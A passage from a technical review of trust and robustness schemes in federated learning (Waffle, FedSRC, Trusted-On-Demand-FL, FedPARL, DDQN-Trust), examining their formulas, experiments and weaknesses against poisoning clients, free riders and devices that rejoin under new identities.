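It is also unclear which attack these figures describe. The table that reports them does not name one, though the surrounding text suggests noise and blur. The same figures for plain averaging and both filters also appear in a comparison with two other detectors, where 40% of clients use a "random block" attack that blanks out half of each image in small blocks. A further table for the block attack repeats the plain-averaging figures but gives different ones for Waffle, such as 49.8 ± 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Two different attacks are unlikely to have produced exactly the same accuracy on three datasets, so at least one table is probably mislabelled. Licciardi and colleagues also describe detection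 of the block attack as almost perfect, but support this only with the accuracy of the final model.

The paper's results also contradict its claim that Waffle improves every aggregation rule. On CIFAR-10, the wavelet filter raised accuracy under all five rules tested, with the largest gain under Multi-Krum, from 46.2 ± 5.9% to 49.5 ± 0.6%. But on FashionMNIST, Krum's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.2% with the filter, and on CIFAR-100 the filter slightly lowered accuracy under every rule except plain averaging.

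The Fourier version shows how damaging false alarms can be. On CIFAR-100 with 40 malicious clients, its recall was 89.7% but its precision was only 40.5%, so it flagged about 89 clients, 53 of them honest. That left 7 honest clients and 4 malicious ones for training. If the accuracy figures come from the same setting, keeping all 40 malicious clients lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, while filtering with the Fourier version lowered it by 5.4. Licciardi and colleagues say high recall is often preferable in this kind of detection, but their results suggest that precision matters more when corruption is mild.

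The clearest gain came from a small test of sentiment classification on text, in which each word was represented by 50 numbers. Of the 100 clients, 40 scrambled those numbers and added noise. The wavelet filter raised accuracy from 38.5 ± 2.0 to 42.7 ± 1.9, compared with 44.8 ± 2.1 with no attack. It flagged no honest clients, and its reported F1 score of 0.73 implies that it caught about 23 of the 40 malicious ones. This attack did more damage than the one on images, so removing just over half of the attackers made a visible difference.

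### What the summary can miss

Each client computes its own summary, and the server cannot check it. A hijacked camera could summarise its original photos, pass the filter, and then train on corrupted ones. Preventing this would require proof of what the device computed. Waffle is therefore better suited to broken sensors than to attackers who know about it, since a camera with a dirty lens would still summarise its photos accurately. An honest gateway with hijacked devices behind it, as in the attack on DÏoT, would also summarise its data accurately, but Licciardi and colleagues tested Waffle only on images and word data, not network traffic.

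Even a truthful summary contains no information about labels, so label flipping does not change it. The filter also runs only once, before training starts, so it cannot detect a sensor that fails later. Licciardi and colleagues leave model poisoning to defences that act during training. They list backdoors and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many clients, as future work.

Waffle may also wrongly exclude unusual honest clients. In the image experiments, the honest clients' data were almost identically distributed. Licciardi and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that class imbalance does not affect Waffle, but a later method by the first author gives reason to doubt that. *RIPPLE in Still Water* (Licciardi, 2026) uses nearly the same summary to group honest clients with similar data, then trains a model for each group. On landmark photos divided by photographer, this reached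 51.8% accuracy, compared with 44.4% for the best rival method. The summary must therefore reflect real differences between honest clients, and a detector that has seen few such differences could mistake a rare client for a damaged one.

RIPPLE also relies on the transform's stability, which should ensure that mild sensor miscalibration changes a client's summary only slightly. This stability helps group similar clients, but it may also cause Waffle to overlook faint corruption.

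Waffle's detector also learns only from noise and blur, and an attacker may corrupt data in other ways. *WASA* (Licciardi, 2026) addresses this with a detector that learns what clean data look like and scores each client by how far its summary departs from that. The server uses the scores to set each client's chance of selection, so a suspicious client may take part less often instead of never. This treats honest devices with unusual data less harshly than exclusion does, although the detector may still treat any unfamiliar data as suspect. It also still depends on a summary that the client computes itself.

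### Letting clients excuse themselves

Waffle's server must know which client sent each summary so that it can exclude corrupted clients. *Empowering Clients* (Talukder, Rana and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Texas at Arlington, describes FedSRC, which spares clients with poor data from useless training without identifying them. Each client tests the shared model on its own data and decides whether to train.

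The test relies on loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the client's labels. Talukder and colleagues observed that clients with bad data tend to have a higher loss on the shared model, even when the server has included their updates in it. After each round, the participating clients report their training losses anonymously, and the server computes a threshold for the next round:

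threshold = median loss + α × spread of the losses

The server sends out the threshold with the model. A selected client runs one small batch of its data through the model and skips the round if the loss is above the threshold. Unlike Waffle's summary, this test can reveal flipped labels, because a reasonably good model will predict different labels. The test also repeats every round, so it can detect a sensor that fails partway through training.

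Clients with unusual data complicate the test, so each client adjusts the threshold for its own mix of classes. It multiplies the threshold by 1 − β × RHI, where RHI is an index from 0 to 1 that is higher when a client has few classes or a very uneven mix, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. This makes participation harder for clients with unusual data, although Talukder and colleagues say it makes it easier. With a threshold of 2.0, β at 0.5 and an RHI of 0.6, a client's limit drops to 1.4, so a loss of 1.6 would exclude it. The stricter limit fits their finding that bad clients with few classes can have a lower loss than good clients with many. Honest clients with unusual data have to rely on a separate rule that lets excluded clients back in occasionally, for example in 10% of rounds.

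The main experiments gave 30% of clients bad data, divided equally among random labels, consistently flipped labels and noisy inputs. Compared with federated averaging, FedSRC raised accuracy from 54.8% to 59.3% on CIFAR-10 with similar data on every client, and from 74.9% to 78.0% on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset with 3,383 clients. It also beat Krum, the median and the trimmed mean on every dataset. These two gains are larger than the wavelet filter's gains on images under federated averaging, but the two filters were tested with different attacks and models. Talukder and colleagues also give no error bars.

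FedSRC reduced computation by up to 55% and communication by up to 30%. The communication figure comes from a test with 60% bad clients, and is about the most the method could save there. A client that abstains must still download the model to test it, so if 60% of clients skip the upload, total traffic falls by half of that, or 30%. With 30% bad clients, the same reasoning gives about 15%. A client that Waffle excludes also skips the download in every round.

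Some of the saving comes from leaving out honest clients. With the best setting of β on FEMNIST, about 37% of clients abstained although only 30% had bad data, so at least a tenth of the honest clients were left out. Bad clients and honest clients with very rare data had similar losses early in training, and their losses separated only later.

FedSRC depends on honest clients even more than Waffle does. Talukder and colleagues assume that an attacker can tamper with a sensor but not with the device that runs the training, because a hijacked device could ignore the threshold and upload anything. They recommend adding a server-side defence against such devices. They also warn that the method may fail when more than about 60% of clients are corrupted. A free rider can abstain in every round and still receive each new model, and the server cannot notice because clients are anonymous.

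Clients can attack FedSRC by reporting false losses, although Talukder and colleagues maintain that it adds no new openings for attack. If nine clients report a loss of 1.0 and a tenth falsely reports 100, the median stays at 1.0, but the spread jumps to about 31. With α at 1.5, the threshold rises to about 48, and every client with bad data passes the test in the next round. The server could lower α when participation rises, or avoid the problem with a measure of spread that one extreme value cannot distort.

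## Recruiting devices that have no track record (Trusted-On-Demand)

Waffle and FedSRC both shrink the pool of clients, which suits a server with more clients than it needs. Where few devices are set up for federated learning, the server may have to recruit more, and it has no record of their past behaviour. *Trust Driven On-Demand Scheme for Client Deployment in Federated Learning* (Chahoud, Mourad and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for this called Trusted-On-Demand-FL, which installs training software on volunteers' devices, estimates how much to trust each new device, and revises that estimate after every round the device takes part in.

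### Turning a device into a client

The software arrives in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Docker and Kubernetes run the containers and manage them across many machines. Each area has an orchestrator, a small server that recruits devices, tracks their movements and keeps their trust scores. The central server holds the shared model.

Containers make recruitment fast. *EasyFL* (2021), a federated learning platform, deployed clients to a cluster in minutes, whereas setting up a single client without containers could take hours. Phones are harder to recruit. *Where is the Testbed for my Federated Learning Research?* (2024) describes a test system that ran containers on single-board computers through Kubernetes, but its builders had to write a separate deployment system for Android phones. In Khalifa University's *Trust issues* (2025), Azzam Mourad,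 one of the designers of Trusted-On-Demand, calls the scheme "deployable today", but its published tests are simulations that use phone data.

Chahoud and colleagues also rely on containers for security, stating that the host device cannot alter the data or the model's parameters once these are inside the container. Ordinary containers do not guarantee this. They separate a program from others on the same machine, but anyone who controls the operating system can read and change their contents. A hijacked TV box could still poison its update, so the scheme depends on its trust scores.

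### A starting value for newcomers

Orchestrators keep a log of each device's location, type and resource use, and of the trust it has earned. When a device arrives with no history, the server collects these logs and trains a decision tree, a model that sorts devices into groups by one feature at a time. At each step, the tree splits on the feature that most reduces the spread of trust within the groups:

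reduction = sd(T) − Σᵢ (|Tᵢ| / |T|) × sd(Tᵢ)

Here T is the set of known devices, the Tᵢ are the groups after the split, and sd is the standard deviation of trust scores within a set. Suppose the logs cover two cameras with trust scores of 0.4 each and two doorbells with 0.2 each. The standard deviation is 0.1 across all four devices and 0 within each group after splitting by type, so a new camera starts at 0.4 and a new doorbell at 0.2.

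This is known as bootstrapping, and Chahoud and colleagues took it from research on cloud computing. *An endorsement-based trust bootstrapping approach for newcomer cloud services* combined it with two levels of protection against dishonest recommendations. Trusted-On-Demand does not protect the orchestrators' logs in this way. Its forerunner, *ON-DEMAND-FL* (Chahoud, Sami and colleagues, 2022), assumes that orchestrators are trustworthy, yet lets an ordinary client device act as one when an area has no small server. An attacker who hijacked that device could use it to vouch for other malicious devices.

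A new device therefore starts with the reputation of similar devices. This works badly for devices that a manufacturer has compromised, like the TV boxes. If the first boxes behave well, every later box of that model starts with high trust, and the manufacturer can begin the attack once enough of them have joined.

### How trust rises and falls

The orchestrator recalculates a client's trust in every round from four measurements:

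trust = (α₁J − α₂A + α₃G − α₄C) / 4

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J | Share of assigned jobs that the device completed |
| A | Number of times its reported accuracy was abnormal |
| G | Number of devices that stayed in its group since the previous round |
| C | Number of contradictions between its log and the orchestrator's |

The orchestrator scales the four terms before adding them. It also sets the weights α, but Chahoud and colleagues give no values for them. *Towards Trust Driven On-Demand Client Deployment in Federated Learning* (Chahoud, Mourad and colleagues, 2023) presented a shorter version that used only completed jobs and the accuracy check.

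The accuracy check is meant to expose flipped labels. In early rounds, the orchestrator sends clients with low trust an old version of the shared model instead of the latest one. Each client tests it on local data and reports the accuracy, which the orchestrator compares with the client's earlier reports:

z = 0.6745 × (accuracy − median) / MAD

MAD is the median distance of the earlier reports from their own median. By default, a score above 3.5 or below −3.5 counts as abnormal. If a client's median is 50% and its MAD is 2 points, a report of 42% scores −2.7 and passes, while 35% scores −5.1 and fails. However, the published algorithm counts only scores above the positive threshold, so as written it would ignore the drop to 35%. Even with that corrected, the test would miss a client that has flipped its labels since the first round, because its reported accuracy would stay steady.

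For the third term, the orchestrator groups devices by type, movement, finishing time, processor and memory. A free rider would finish early and drift away from its group, but so might an honest phone if its owner started a new job across town. For the fourth term, neighbouring devices exchange logs, and the orchestrator looks for discrepancies. The devices also learn one another's trust levels, which could help an attacker decide when to pause its attack to avoid detection.

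If all the weights are 1 and each term runs from 0 to 1, the highest possible score is (1 + 1) / 4, or 0.5, not the 1 that Chahoud and colleagues give for a faultless device. A client that completes every job and keeps its group but fails every accuracy check scores 0.25, the same as an honest device that completes half its jobs and keeps half its group. The orchestrator could separate them by raising α₂, but Chahoud and colleagues do not test any choice of weights.

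### How the search chooses clients

The server selects clients using five objectives, whose weights add up to 1. The first two are to select few clients, which saves energy and bandwidth, and to keep their total trust high. The other three favour clients from different accuracy groups, clients that move between areas and so collect more varied data, and areas where orchestrators report a shortage of trusted devices. The values of the weights matter a great deal, because adding any client with positive trust raises total trust, and only the weight on the first objective limits the number of clients. Chahoud and colleagues do not report these values.

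A device is eligible only if it has enough processor capacity, memory, disk space and battery, and if the server predicts that it will stay in the area for a whole round. These predictions can be wrong. According to Khalifa University, one simulation failed because every device in the location data had moved away.

There are more than a thousand trillion possible combinations of 50 devices, too many to check, so the server uses a genetic algorithm. Each solution is a string of 50 digits, with a 1 for each device chosen and a 0 for the rest. The algorithm starts with random strings and repairs any that break a rule, for example by moving a container from an overloaded device to another in the same area. It then repeatedly picks the better of two strings, splices pairs of the picked strings together, and flips each digit with a probability of 1 in 50, which averages one flip per string. It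 keeps the solutions that no other solution beats on every objective.

### What a discarded round costs

The server discards a round if too few updates arrive. This rule protects against dropouts but not against poisoning, because a poisoned update counts toward the minimum as much as an honest one.

Suppose the server selects 15 clients, needs at least 10 updates and receives 9. With five local epochs per client, the round wastes 45 epochs of completed training, 15 downloads and 9 uploads, plus any work the other six devices did before they dropped out. Chahoud and colleagues do not say how many updates they required.

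The Trusted-On-Demand paper reports fewer discarded rounds than random selection, but gives no count. The closest figures come from its 2022 forerunner, which recruits devices in the same way but has no trust scores and was tested without attackers. It discarded about 10% of 50 rounds, compared with more than 50% under random selection. The server therefore started about 1.1 rounds for every useful one instead of at least 2, which saves at least 44% of the resources if every round uses the same amount. The forerunner also converged in 6 to 8 rounds instead of 14 to 18. It began with 5 clients per round and increased to between 15 and 20.

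None of this saving can be due to trust. The earlier scheme checked devices' batteries and when they were expected to leave, while the random baseline picked a fixed share of clients whether or not they could finish. A baseline that skipped devices with flat batteries would probably have achieved much of the same saving.

The same is true of a related system by the group. *On-Demand Model and Client Deployment in Federated Learning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chahoud, Sami and colleagues, 2024) replaces the genetic algorithm with a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and reward which action is worth most in each state. The system used at least 92% of rounds, whereas default selection discarded over 60%. The journal version (2025) reports 20% to 50% fewer learning rounds than existing approaches. The network's objectives cover the number of clients, the variety of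 their data, their local accuracy and the orchestrators' requests, but not trust.

None of these savings accounts for the resources used in recruiting a device. A container image with a machine-learning library can easily take up 500 megabytes. The larger of McMahan and colleagues' digit recognisers transfers about 13.3 megabytes per round, counting both upload and download, so downloading the image would use as much data as about 38 rounds of training. A device that leaves after a few rounds would not contribute enough to justify the download.

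### Tests with 50 simulated phones

The experiments used the Mobile Data Challenge dataset, a record of phone users' movements. Chahoud and colleagues grouped the locations into 20 places in six areas and trained a small neural network to predict where each user would go next. The 50 clients had 200 to 1,500 records each, and their data were non-IID. A model trained on all the data in one place reached 60% accuracy, and Trusted-On-Demand reached 50%. The 2022 forerunner had also reached 50% on this dataset, so the trust scores appear not to reduce accuracy when every client is honest.

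The model converged by round 20 with starting values from the decision tree and took longer with random ones. But random values are a weak baseline, because it would be more sensible for a server without a decision tree to give every newcomer the same value. The experiment does not show whether the tree would work better than a uniform value.

The tests against attackers are harder to interpret because the paper does not state what share of clients were malicious. In one test, the researchers added clients that hid data from their containers and behaved erratically. Three devices kept changing groups and received lower trust scores, while accuracy stayed close to that of a run without attackers. If those three were the only attackers among 50 clients, they made up 6%. The researchers had designed the attackers' behaviour to trigger the group check, so the result is weak evidence that the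 check would catch attackers who try to avoid it.

In another test, where malicious clients flipped labels, Trusted-On-Demand kept its accuracy high, while a version that used the trust score from DDQN-Trust never exceeded 30%. That score relies on resource use and cannot detect flipped labels. The paper does not compare the scheme with Krum, the median or the trimmed mean. It also does not test the same search without the trust objective, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from trust and how much from choosing varied clients.

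### Returning under a new identity

A starting value above zero gives a distrusted device a reason to leave and come back as a newcomer. In the earlier example, a label flipper that fails every accuracy check has a score of 0.25, while a new camera starts at 0.4. The attacker gains by returning whenever its score falls below the starting value for its type. It could also claim to be a type with a better reputation, if the server doesn't verify the claim.

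The trust formula makes returning even more attractive because it ignores the length of a device's record. Completing one job out of one earns the same full marks as completing 500 out of 500. A returning device also has no abnormal reports or contradictions on its record. If it behaves well, it could reach the maximum score in its second round, as soon as it has a previous group to compare with.

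Chahoud and colleagues say, in a single sentence, that an expelled client cannot re-enter under a different ID because the server has installed software on the device. They didn't test this claim or explain how the server would recognise a device after its owner had wiped it. They also don't say how low a score must fall before the server expels a device.

*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) lists identity as a separate problem from trust in a client's data or training. It proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a fact without revealing anything else. With one, a client could prove that it holds a valid credential without showing which. This would stop an expelled device from rejoining only if each device could get just one credential and the server could revoke it. It would do little against the operator of a large botnet, who can replace an expelled device with another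 real device.

### Newcomers that never get a turn

Because the search favours high trust, an honest newcomer with a low starting score may never be chosen, and it cannot raise its score without training. Chahoud and colleagues therefore limit the proportion of highly trusted clients in each round. If a solution exceeds the limit, the repair step replaces some of those clients with less trusted devices.

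The limit only partly helps newcomers, because the places it frees are open to every device below the "highly trusted" threshold, including those that lost trust through bad behaviour, and the search still prefers devices with higher scores. A newcomer has a better chance in an area short of trusted clients, which another objective favours, but could wait indefinitely in a well-served area. The paper doesn't give values for the limit or the threshold, or report how many newcomers were chosen.

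Changing the starting value cannot solve both problems, because it helps or hinders honest newcomers and returning attackers alike. A server could instead reserve a few places in each round for devices with no record and fill them at random. With two places per round and 20 newcomers waiting, each would wait ten rounds on average, whatever its starting score. Some of those places would go to attackers, so the server would also need to limit the size of newcomers' updates.

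## Scoring past behaviour and reducing the work assigned (FedPARL)

A server can give every device the same starting trust score and adjust it as the device takes part, which avoids having to estimate a newcomer's reputation. *FedPARL* (Imteaj and Amini, 2021) used such a score in an early attempt to combine trust with savings in computation. The server first shrinks the model, then chooses clients by their trust scores and resources, and lets weak devices train for fewer local epochs. The scoring comes from *FedAR* (2020), an earlier scheme for mobile robots by the same researchers.

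### Pruning the model on the server

Pruning removes parameters that contribute little to a model's output. FedPARL's server trains the model on a small sample of data, removes the weights closest to zero in each layer, and repeats both steps until the model reaches a target size. It then sends the smaller model to the clients. The server can also prune again after each round to reflect the clients' training.

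The sample may be the server's own data, or the server may ask clients to send a small part of theirs. FedPARL extends the method in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018), which states that sending local data to the server violates federated learning's key privacy assumption. Imteaj and Amini raise much the same objection to other methods in their review of earlier work. In a factory, the sample could include the electricity readings that reveal the plant's capacity.

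Because clients choose which examples to share, a hijacked device could also send mislabelled ones and influence which weights the server removes. Even correctly labelled examples can lead to poor pruning. In one test, pruning with 25 examples gave a less accurate model than pruning with 10, and Imteaj and Amini suggest that the random sample had missed some classes. A small sample could also miss a rare device's data.

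*Model Pruning Enables Efficient Federated Learning on Edge Devices* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which Imteaj and Amini cite, describes PruneFL, a way to prune a model without moving any data. One powerful and trusted client first prunes the model using its own data. In two of the three image tests, 200 examples were enough for this step. The server then revises the model every 50 rounds using all the clients' updates, and can restore weights that turn out to matter. These revisions are necessary because a model pruned by only one client did not reach the best accuracy.

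A pruned model doesn't always need less computation. Jiang and colleagues point out that most implementations keep every weight and multiply the removed ones by zero, which adds work. FedPARL may have had this problem, since Imteaj and Amini pruned with a standard TensorFlow tool. Imteaj's 2022 dissertation covering both schemes, *Distributed Machine Learning Algorithms for Resource-Constrained Heterogeneous Internet-of-Things Environments*, reports that pruning at 80% left 20,410 trainable parameters out of 40,805, about half, when a fifth would be expected. The larger number probably includes the tool's masks, the zeros and ones that mark which weights to keep. A network with twelve 3-by-3 filters, one pooling step and ten outputs has exactly 20,410 parameters before any pruning. If this explanation is right, the clients could transmit a smaller file but had to compute as much as before.

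Jiang and colleagues wrote code to skip the removed weights and timed it on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. With the most heavily pruned model, communication time fell from 35.9 seconds per round to 1.0, and computation time from 11.2 seconds to 6.3. Computation time fell less because the new code sped up only the forward half of each training step. PruneFL reached 80% accuracy at recognising handwriting in a third of the time ordinary federated learning took. An older Raspberry Pi ran out of memory on the first batch when training a different model at full size, but could train pruned versions of it.

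### Points for finishing on time

Before each round, interested devices report their memory, battery, bandwidth and amount of data, and the server drops those that do not meet the task's requirements. It ranks the rest by trust and resources, keeps a top fraction, and picks the round's clients at random from that group. Trust scores change as follows.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Device joins | 50 to start |
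| Device is willing and able to train, but the server doesn't choose it | +1 |
| Update arrives on time | +8 |
| Update is late, and the client has been late less than 20% of the time | −2 (penalty) |
| Update is late, and the client has been late at least 20% but less than 50% of the time | −8 (blame) |
| Client has been late at least 50% of the time, or sends a harmful update | −16 (ban) |

A banned client can still be selected, but its lower rank makes this less likely. The server divides the score by 100 to get a trust value that should lie between 0 and 1. However, a new client reaches 106 points after seven punctual rounds, and Imteaj and Amini mention no cap.

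The next table shows three clients that train in every round. The reliable client is late only in round 6, the slow client is late every second round, and the attacker sends a harmful update every third round. In this example, the server is assumed to detect each harmful update and give it no points for punctuality.

| After round | Reliable client | Slow client | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
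| 2 | 66 | 42 | 66 |
| 3 | 74 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 82 | 34 | 58 |
| 5 | 90 | 42 | 66 |
| 6 | 88 | 26 | 50 |

The reliable client loses only 2 points in round 6 because it has been late once in six rounds. The slow client loses 16 points each time and ends with a score far below the attacker's, although it never harmed the model.

The printed formula for lateness may penalise some slow clients too lightly. It divides a client's late updates by the number of rounds so far, whereas the text refers to the rounds in which the client took part. If a client trains in 10 of the first 100 rounds and is late every time, the formula gives a lateness of 10%, and the client loses just 2 points for its next late update.

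The single point for waiting is too small to give newcomers a fair chance. After ten rounds, a client that trained on time in every round has 130 points, while one that volunteered every round but was never selected has 60. Clients that the server happens to select early therefore build a lead, which grows by 7 points per round.

### Poisoning every third round

A device gains 16 points from two punctual rounds, which exactly offsets the penalty for one ban. The attacker in the table therefore returns to its starting score after every third round, and could send 100 harmful updates in 300 rounds. An attacker that poisoned only every tenth round would gain 56 points per ten-round cycle.

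The attacker still falls behind clients that are always punctual, which gain 24 points every three rounds. If there were plenty of these clients, the server would seldom choose the attacker. But FedPARL is for fleets with many weak devices, where a score of 50 may be higher than those of most honest devices.

This weakness affects other reputation systems too. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that an attacker may behave well to gain trust and attack later. One remedy is to make trust slower to regain than to lose. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server multiplies a client's score by a number below 1 after a bad round and by a number slightly above 1 after a good one. If a bad round halves the score and a good one raises it by 5%, a client needs 15 good rounds to recover from one bad one. However, the server lowers the score of everyone who took part in the bad round,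 so honest clients also lose trust for a while.

A moving average also reflects past behaviour for longer than FedPARL's points do. Suppose the server keeps nine tenths of the old score each round and adds 0.1 if the update was good. A client that poisons every third round settles between 0.63 and 0.70, while an honest one stays near 1. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) tested a moving average of this kind against clients that began reversing their updates in round 10. Those clients' scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30. Some clients temporarily raised their scores around rounds 40 to 50 by sending honest updates, but the average kept them from regaining trust quickly.

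### Which updates count as harmful

All of this depends on detecting harmful updates. FedPARL's server compares each client's model with the global model and treats the update as harmful if the difference exceeds a threshold, γ. Imteaj and Amini let γ change during training, since honest clients' models differ more from the global model in early rounds, but they give no values for the threshold.

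A free rider that returns the global model unchanged always passes this test, so it can earn 8 points every round. An honest doorbell in a group of cameras is more likely to fail the test.

The text and the printed algorithm also disagree about the penalty. According to the text, any client that sends an improper model loses 16 points. The algorithm first checks whether the update arrived on time. If so, it adds 8 points, and otherwise it records the client as late. The tests for lateness and harm come after this, and their effect depends on whether they belong to the branch for late updates:

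- If they do, the server never tests a punctual update for harm, so a harmful one earns 8 points.
- If they apply to every update, a harmful one from a client that is never late earns 8 points, then loses 2 and 16, for a net loss of 10.

The first reading is more plausible, because under the second the server would deduct 2 points for lateness from honest clients in every round they finished on time. But under the first, an attacker could poison every round and keep gaining trust, without needing to alternate. Under either reading, the server skips the test for harm when a client's lateness is between 20% and 50%, because that test comes after an "else". To match the text, the algorithm would have to test for harm before awarding any points.

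If an update arrives on time, FedPARL's server adds it to the global model before revising the client's score, so even a correct penalty would come too late to protect the current round. In *FedAR*, the server used FoolsGold, a method that looks for suspiciously similar updates, and could reject an update before merging it. The description of FedPARL doesn't mention this safeguard.

### Fewer epochs for weak devices

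Li and colleagues' method, FedProx, accepts partial work from stragglers instead of discarding it as FedAvg does. Devices that do different amounts of work can drift apart, so each client minimises

h(w) = F(w) + (μ / 2) × ‖w − w_global‖²

Here F(w) is the model's error on the client's own data, w_global is the model the server sent out, and μ sets how strongly the second part, the proximal term, keeps the client's model close to w_global. Suppose the model has a single parameter, which is 1 in w_global, and the client's error is ½(w − 3)². Full training would move the parameter to 3 if μ is 0, to 2 if μ is 1, and to 1.5 if μ is 3.

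Li and colleagues tested FedProx with ten devices per round and a target of 20 local epochs. Each straggler completed a random number of epochs between 1 and 20. When nine of the ten devices are stragglers, they complete about 95 of the round's 115 epochs on average. FedAvg discards this work, which is 83% of the round's training, while FedProx uses it. In highly heterogeneous settings, FedProx raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points.

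FedPARL also sets each device's workload in advance according to its resources. If the task calls for 200 local epochs, a device with enough resources for 70% of the work does 140, and one with enough for 30% does 60. This should let more weak devices finish on time and keep their trust scores. But the reward doesn't depend on the amount of work, so a device that falsely reports a nearly flat battery could do a few epochs and earn the same 8 points as one that did all 200.

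Imteaj and Amini also present the proximal term as a remedy for false updates. It can help when an honest device trains on bad data, because it limits how far the model moves. But the client applies the term itself, so an attacker who controls the training software can leave it out.

### Tests of FedPARL

The trust scores come from a test with 12 mobile robots. The FedPARL paper describes eight as unreliable, two as short of resources and two as sending low-quality models to simulate a poisoning attack. "Unreliable" is probably a mistake, since FedAR used the same split with eight reliable robots. The FedPARL paper charts the scores of four robots over time, but does not show whether the scores kept poisoned updates out or improved the model.

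The attack in FedAR was also small. Each reliable robot had 1,000 images covering all ten digits, while the other four had 300 or 400 images of three or four digits. Two of those four sent low-quality models, and together they held at most 700 of the 9,300 images, or 7.5% of the weight in an average weighted by image count.

Imteaj's dissertation also tests the lateness thresholds. When the mild 2-point penalty applied to clients that were late up to 70% of the time, the server kept choosing a repeatedly slow robot. Imteaj concludes that even marginal changes to the thresholds reduce accuracy. But moving a threshold from 20% to 70% is a large change, and the accompanying chart shows trust scores, not accuracy.

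The main experiments compared FedPARL with FedAvg and FedProx on larger simulated fleets:

| Data | Clients | How the data differ |
|---|---|---|
| Four synthetic datasets | 30 | One with the same distribution on every client, three increasingly uneven |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,000 | Two digits per client |
| Sent140 (sentiment of tweets) | 772 | Tweets divided among clients |

The server chose ten clients per round, and Imteaj and Amini made 0%, 50% or 90% of them stragglers. They report that FedPARL was more accurate than both rivals, especially when most clients were stragglers. They present the results as curves and do not state the size of the gains. They repeatedly describe "higher training loss" as an improvement, although lower loss is better and they say elsewhere that FedPARL's loss was lower.

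FedAvg did better on the synthetic dataset in which every client had the same data distribution. Li and colleagues had similarly found that FedAvg handles dropped devices well when clients' data are alike, because the model can learn almost everything it needs from the remaining clients. The proximal term can then slow training for little benefit, and pruning also reduces accuracy somewhat.

None of these tests separates the effect of trust from that of pruning and partial work. Comparing FedAvg with FedProx at μ = 0 isolates partial work, but FedPARL differs from FedProx in pruning, selection by resources, selection by trust and the way it assigns epochs. Imteaj and Amini never remove these one at a time. They describe poisoning only for the robots, so the main comparison may have included no attackers for the trust score to detect. It is also unclear what selection contributed when they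 fixed the share of stragglers among the chosen clients. Running FedProx with only trust scores added, with and without attackers, would have isolated the effect of trust.

### Pruning and partial work since FedPARL

Removing scattered weights makes a model smaller but not necessarily faster. The later *Federated Pruning* (2022) removes whole structures from the network, so the smaller model needs no masks or special code to skip zeros. The paper argues that this model runs more efficiently on real devices than PruneFL's.

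*Clients Eligibility-Based Lightweight Protocol in Federated Learning* (2024) also uses FedPARL's combination of methods, for intrusion detection on devices with limited battery, memory and bandwidth. The protocol again uses sample-based pruning and a modified form of FedAvg.

FedProx has become a standard baseline, as in Alkazaz's tests of poisoned detectors. *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025), a review, reports that FedProx trains stably on uneven data but has two remaining problems. Its results depend strongly on the choice of μ, and the server still works in synchronised rounds that need reliable connections. FedAR had avoided the second problem by merging each update as it arrived.

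FedPARL's server prunes the model to a target size that someone has to choose beforehand. The newer *Lightweight Federated Learning Over Wireless Edge Networks* (2026) instead derives formulas for how much of the model to prune and how coarsely to round the numbers that clients send, subject to limits on delay and energy. It then uses a search procedure to set the transmission power.

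## Reading trust from processor and memory use, and learning whom to schedule (DDQN-Trust)

In FedPARL, a free rider can earn full points by returning the model unchanged and on time. Measuring each device's processor time would make this easier to detect, because training takes far more of it than sending back a copy. Rjoub, Wahab and colleagues (2020), in *A Trust and Energy-Aware Double Deep Reinforcement Learning Scheduling Strategy*, proposed a trust score based on each device's processor and memory use. A device that uses too little may be skipping the training, while one that uses too much may be doing extra work for a malicious purpose, such as making the model misclassify certain inputs.

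The group, based mainly at Concordia University in Montreal, combined this score with a scheduler that learns from experience which devices to choose. It named the combination DDQN-Trust in *Trust-driven reinforcement selection strategy for federated learning on IoT devices* (2022). *Trust-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning for Federated Learning Client Selection* (Rjoub, Wahab and colleagues, 2022) applied the trust score to a system that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

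### Comparing a device with its own past

An edge server, which is a small server near the devices, monitors each device's use of processor, memory, bandwidth and disk. For each resource it computes a modified Z-score, the measure that Trusted-On-Demand applies to reported accuracy:

z = 0.6745 × (use − median) / MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is again the median distance of the device's readings from their median. Suppose a device's processor use has been 34%, 36%, 40%, 44% and 47%. The median is 40%, the distances from it are 6, 4, 0, 4 and 7, and the MAD is 4. If use then jumps to 62%, the Z-score is 0.6745 × 22 / 4, or about 3.7.

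The factor 0.6745 scales the result to be comparable to a number of standard deviations, since half the values in a bell-shaped distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the middle. Extreme readings have little effect on the median and the MAD. Neither would have changed if the 47% had been 100%, whereas a single false report can distort the threshold in FedSRC.

Rjoub and colleagues do not give the Z-score at which use becomes abnormal. With Trusted-On-Demand's limit of 3.5, the normal range for this device is 19% to 61% of its processor, so 62% is just high enough to count as abnormal.

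The steadier a device has been, the narrower its permitted range. With a median of 40% and a MAD of 0.5, the range is 37% to 43%. With a MAD of 12, the upper limit is 102% and the lower one is below zero, so no reading would count as abnormal. An attacker could exploit this by making a device's workload erratic from the start.

### From abnormal readings to a trust score

The server combines the abnormal readings as follows:

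trust = (sum of the abnormal proportions) / (number of abnormal resources)

A device with no abnormal readings has a trust of 100%. Rjoub and colleagues do not define the "proportion" in the formula. If it were the excess over the limit, a device that overused its processor more would wrongly get a higher trust score.

The formula makes sense for overuse if the proportion is the limit divided by the actual use. With an upper limit of 61%, a device at 62% then scores 0.98 and one at 100% scores 0.61. For underuse, the proportion has to be the actual use divided by the limit, so a device at 5% with a lower limit of 19% scores 0.26.

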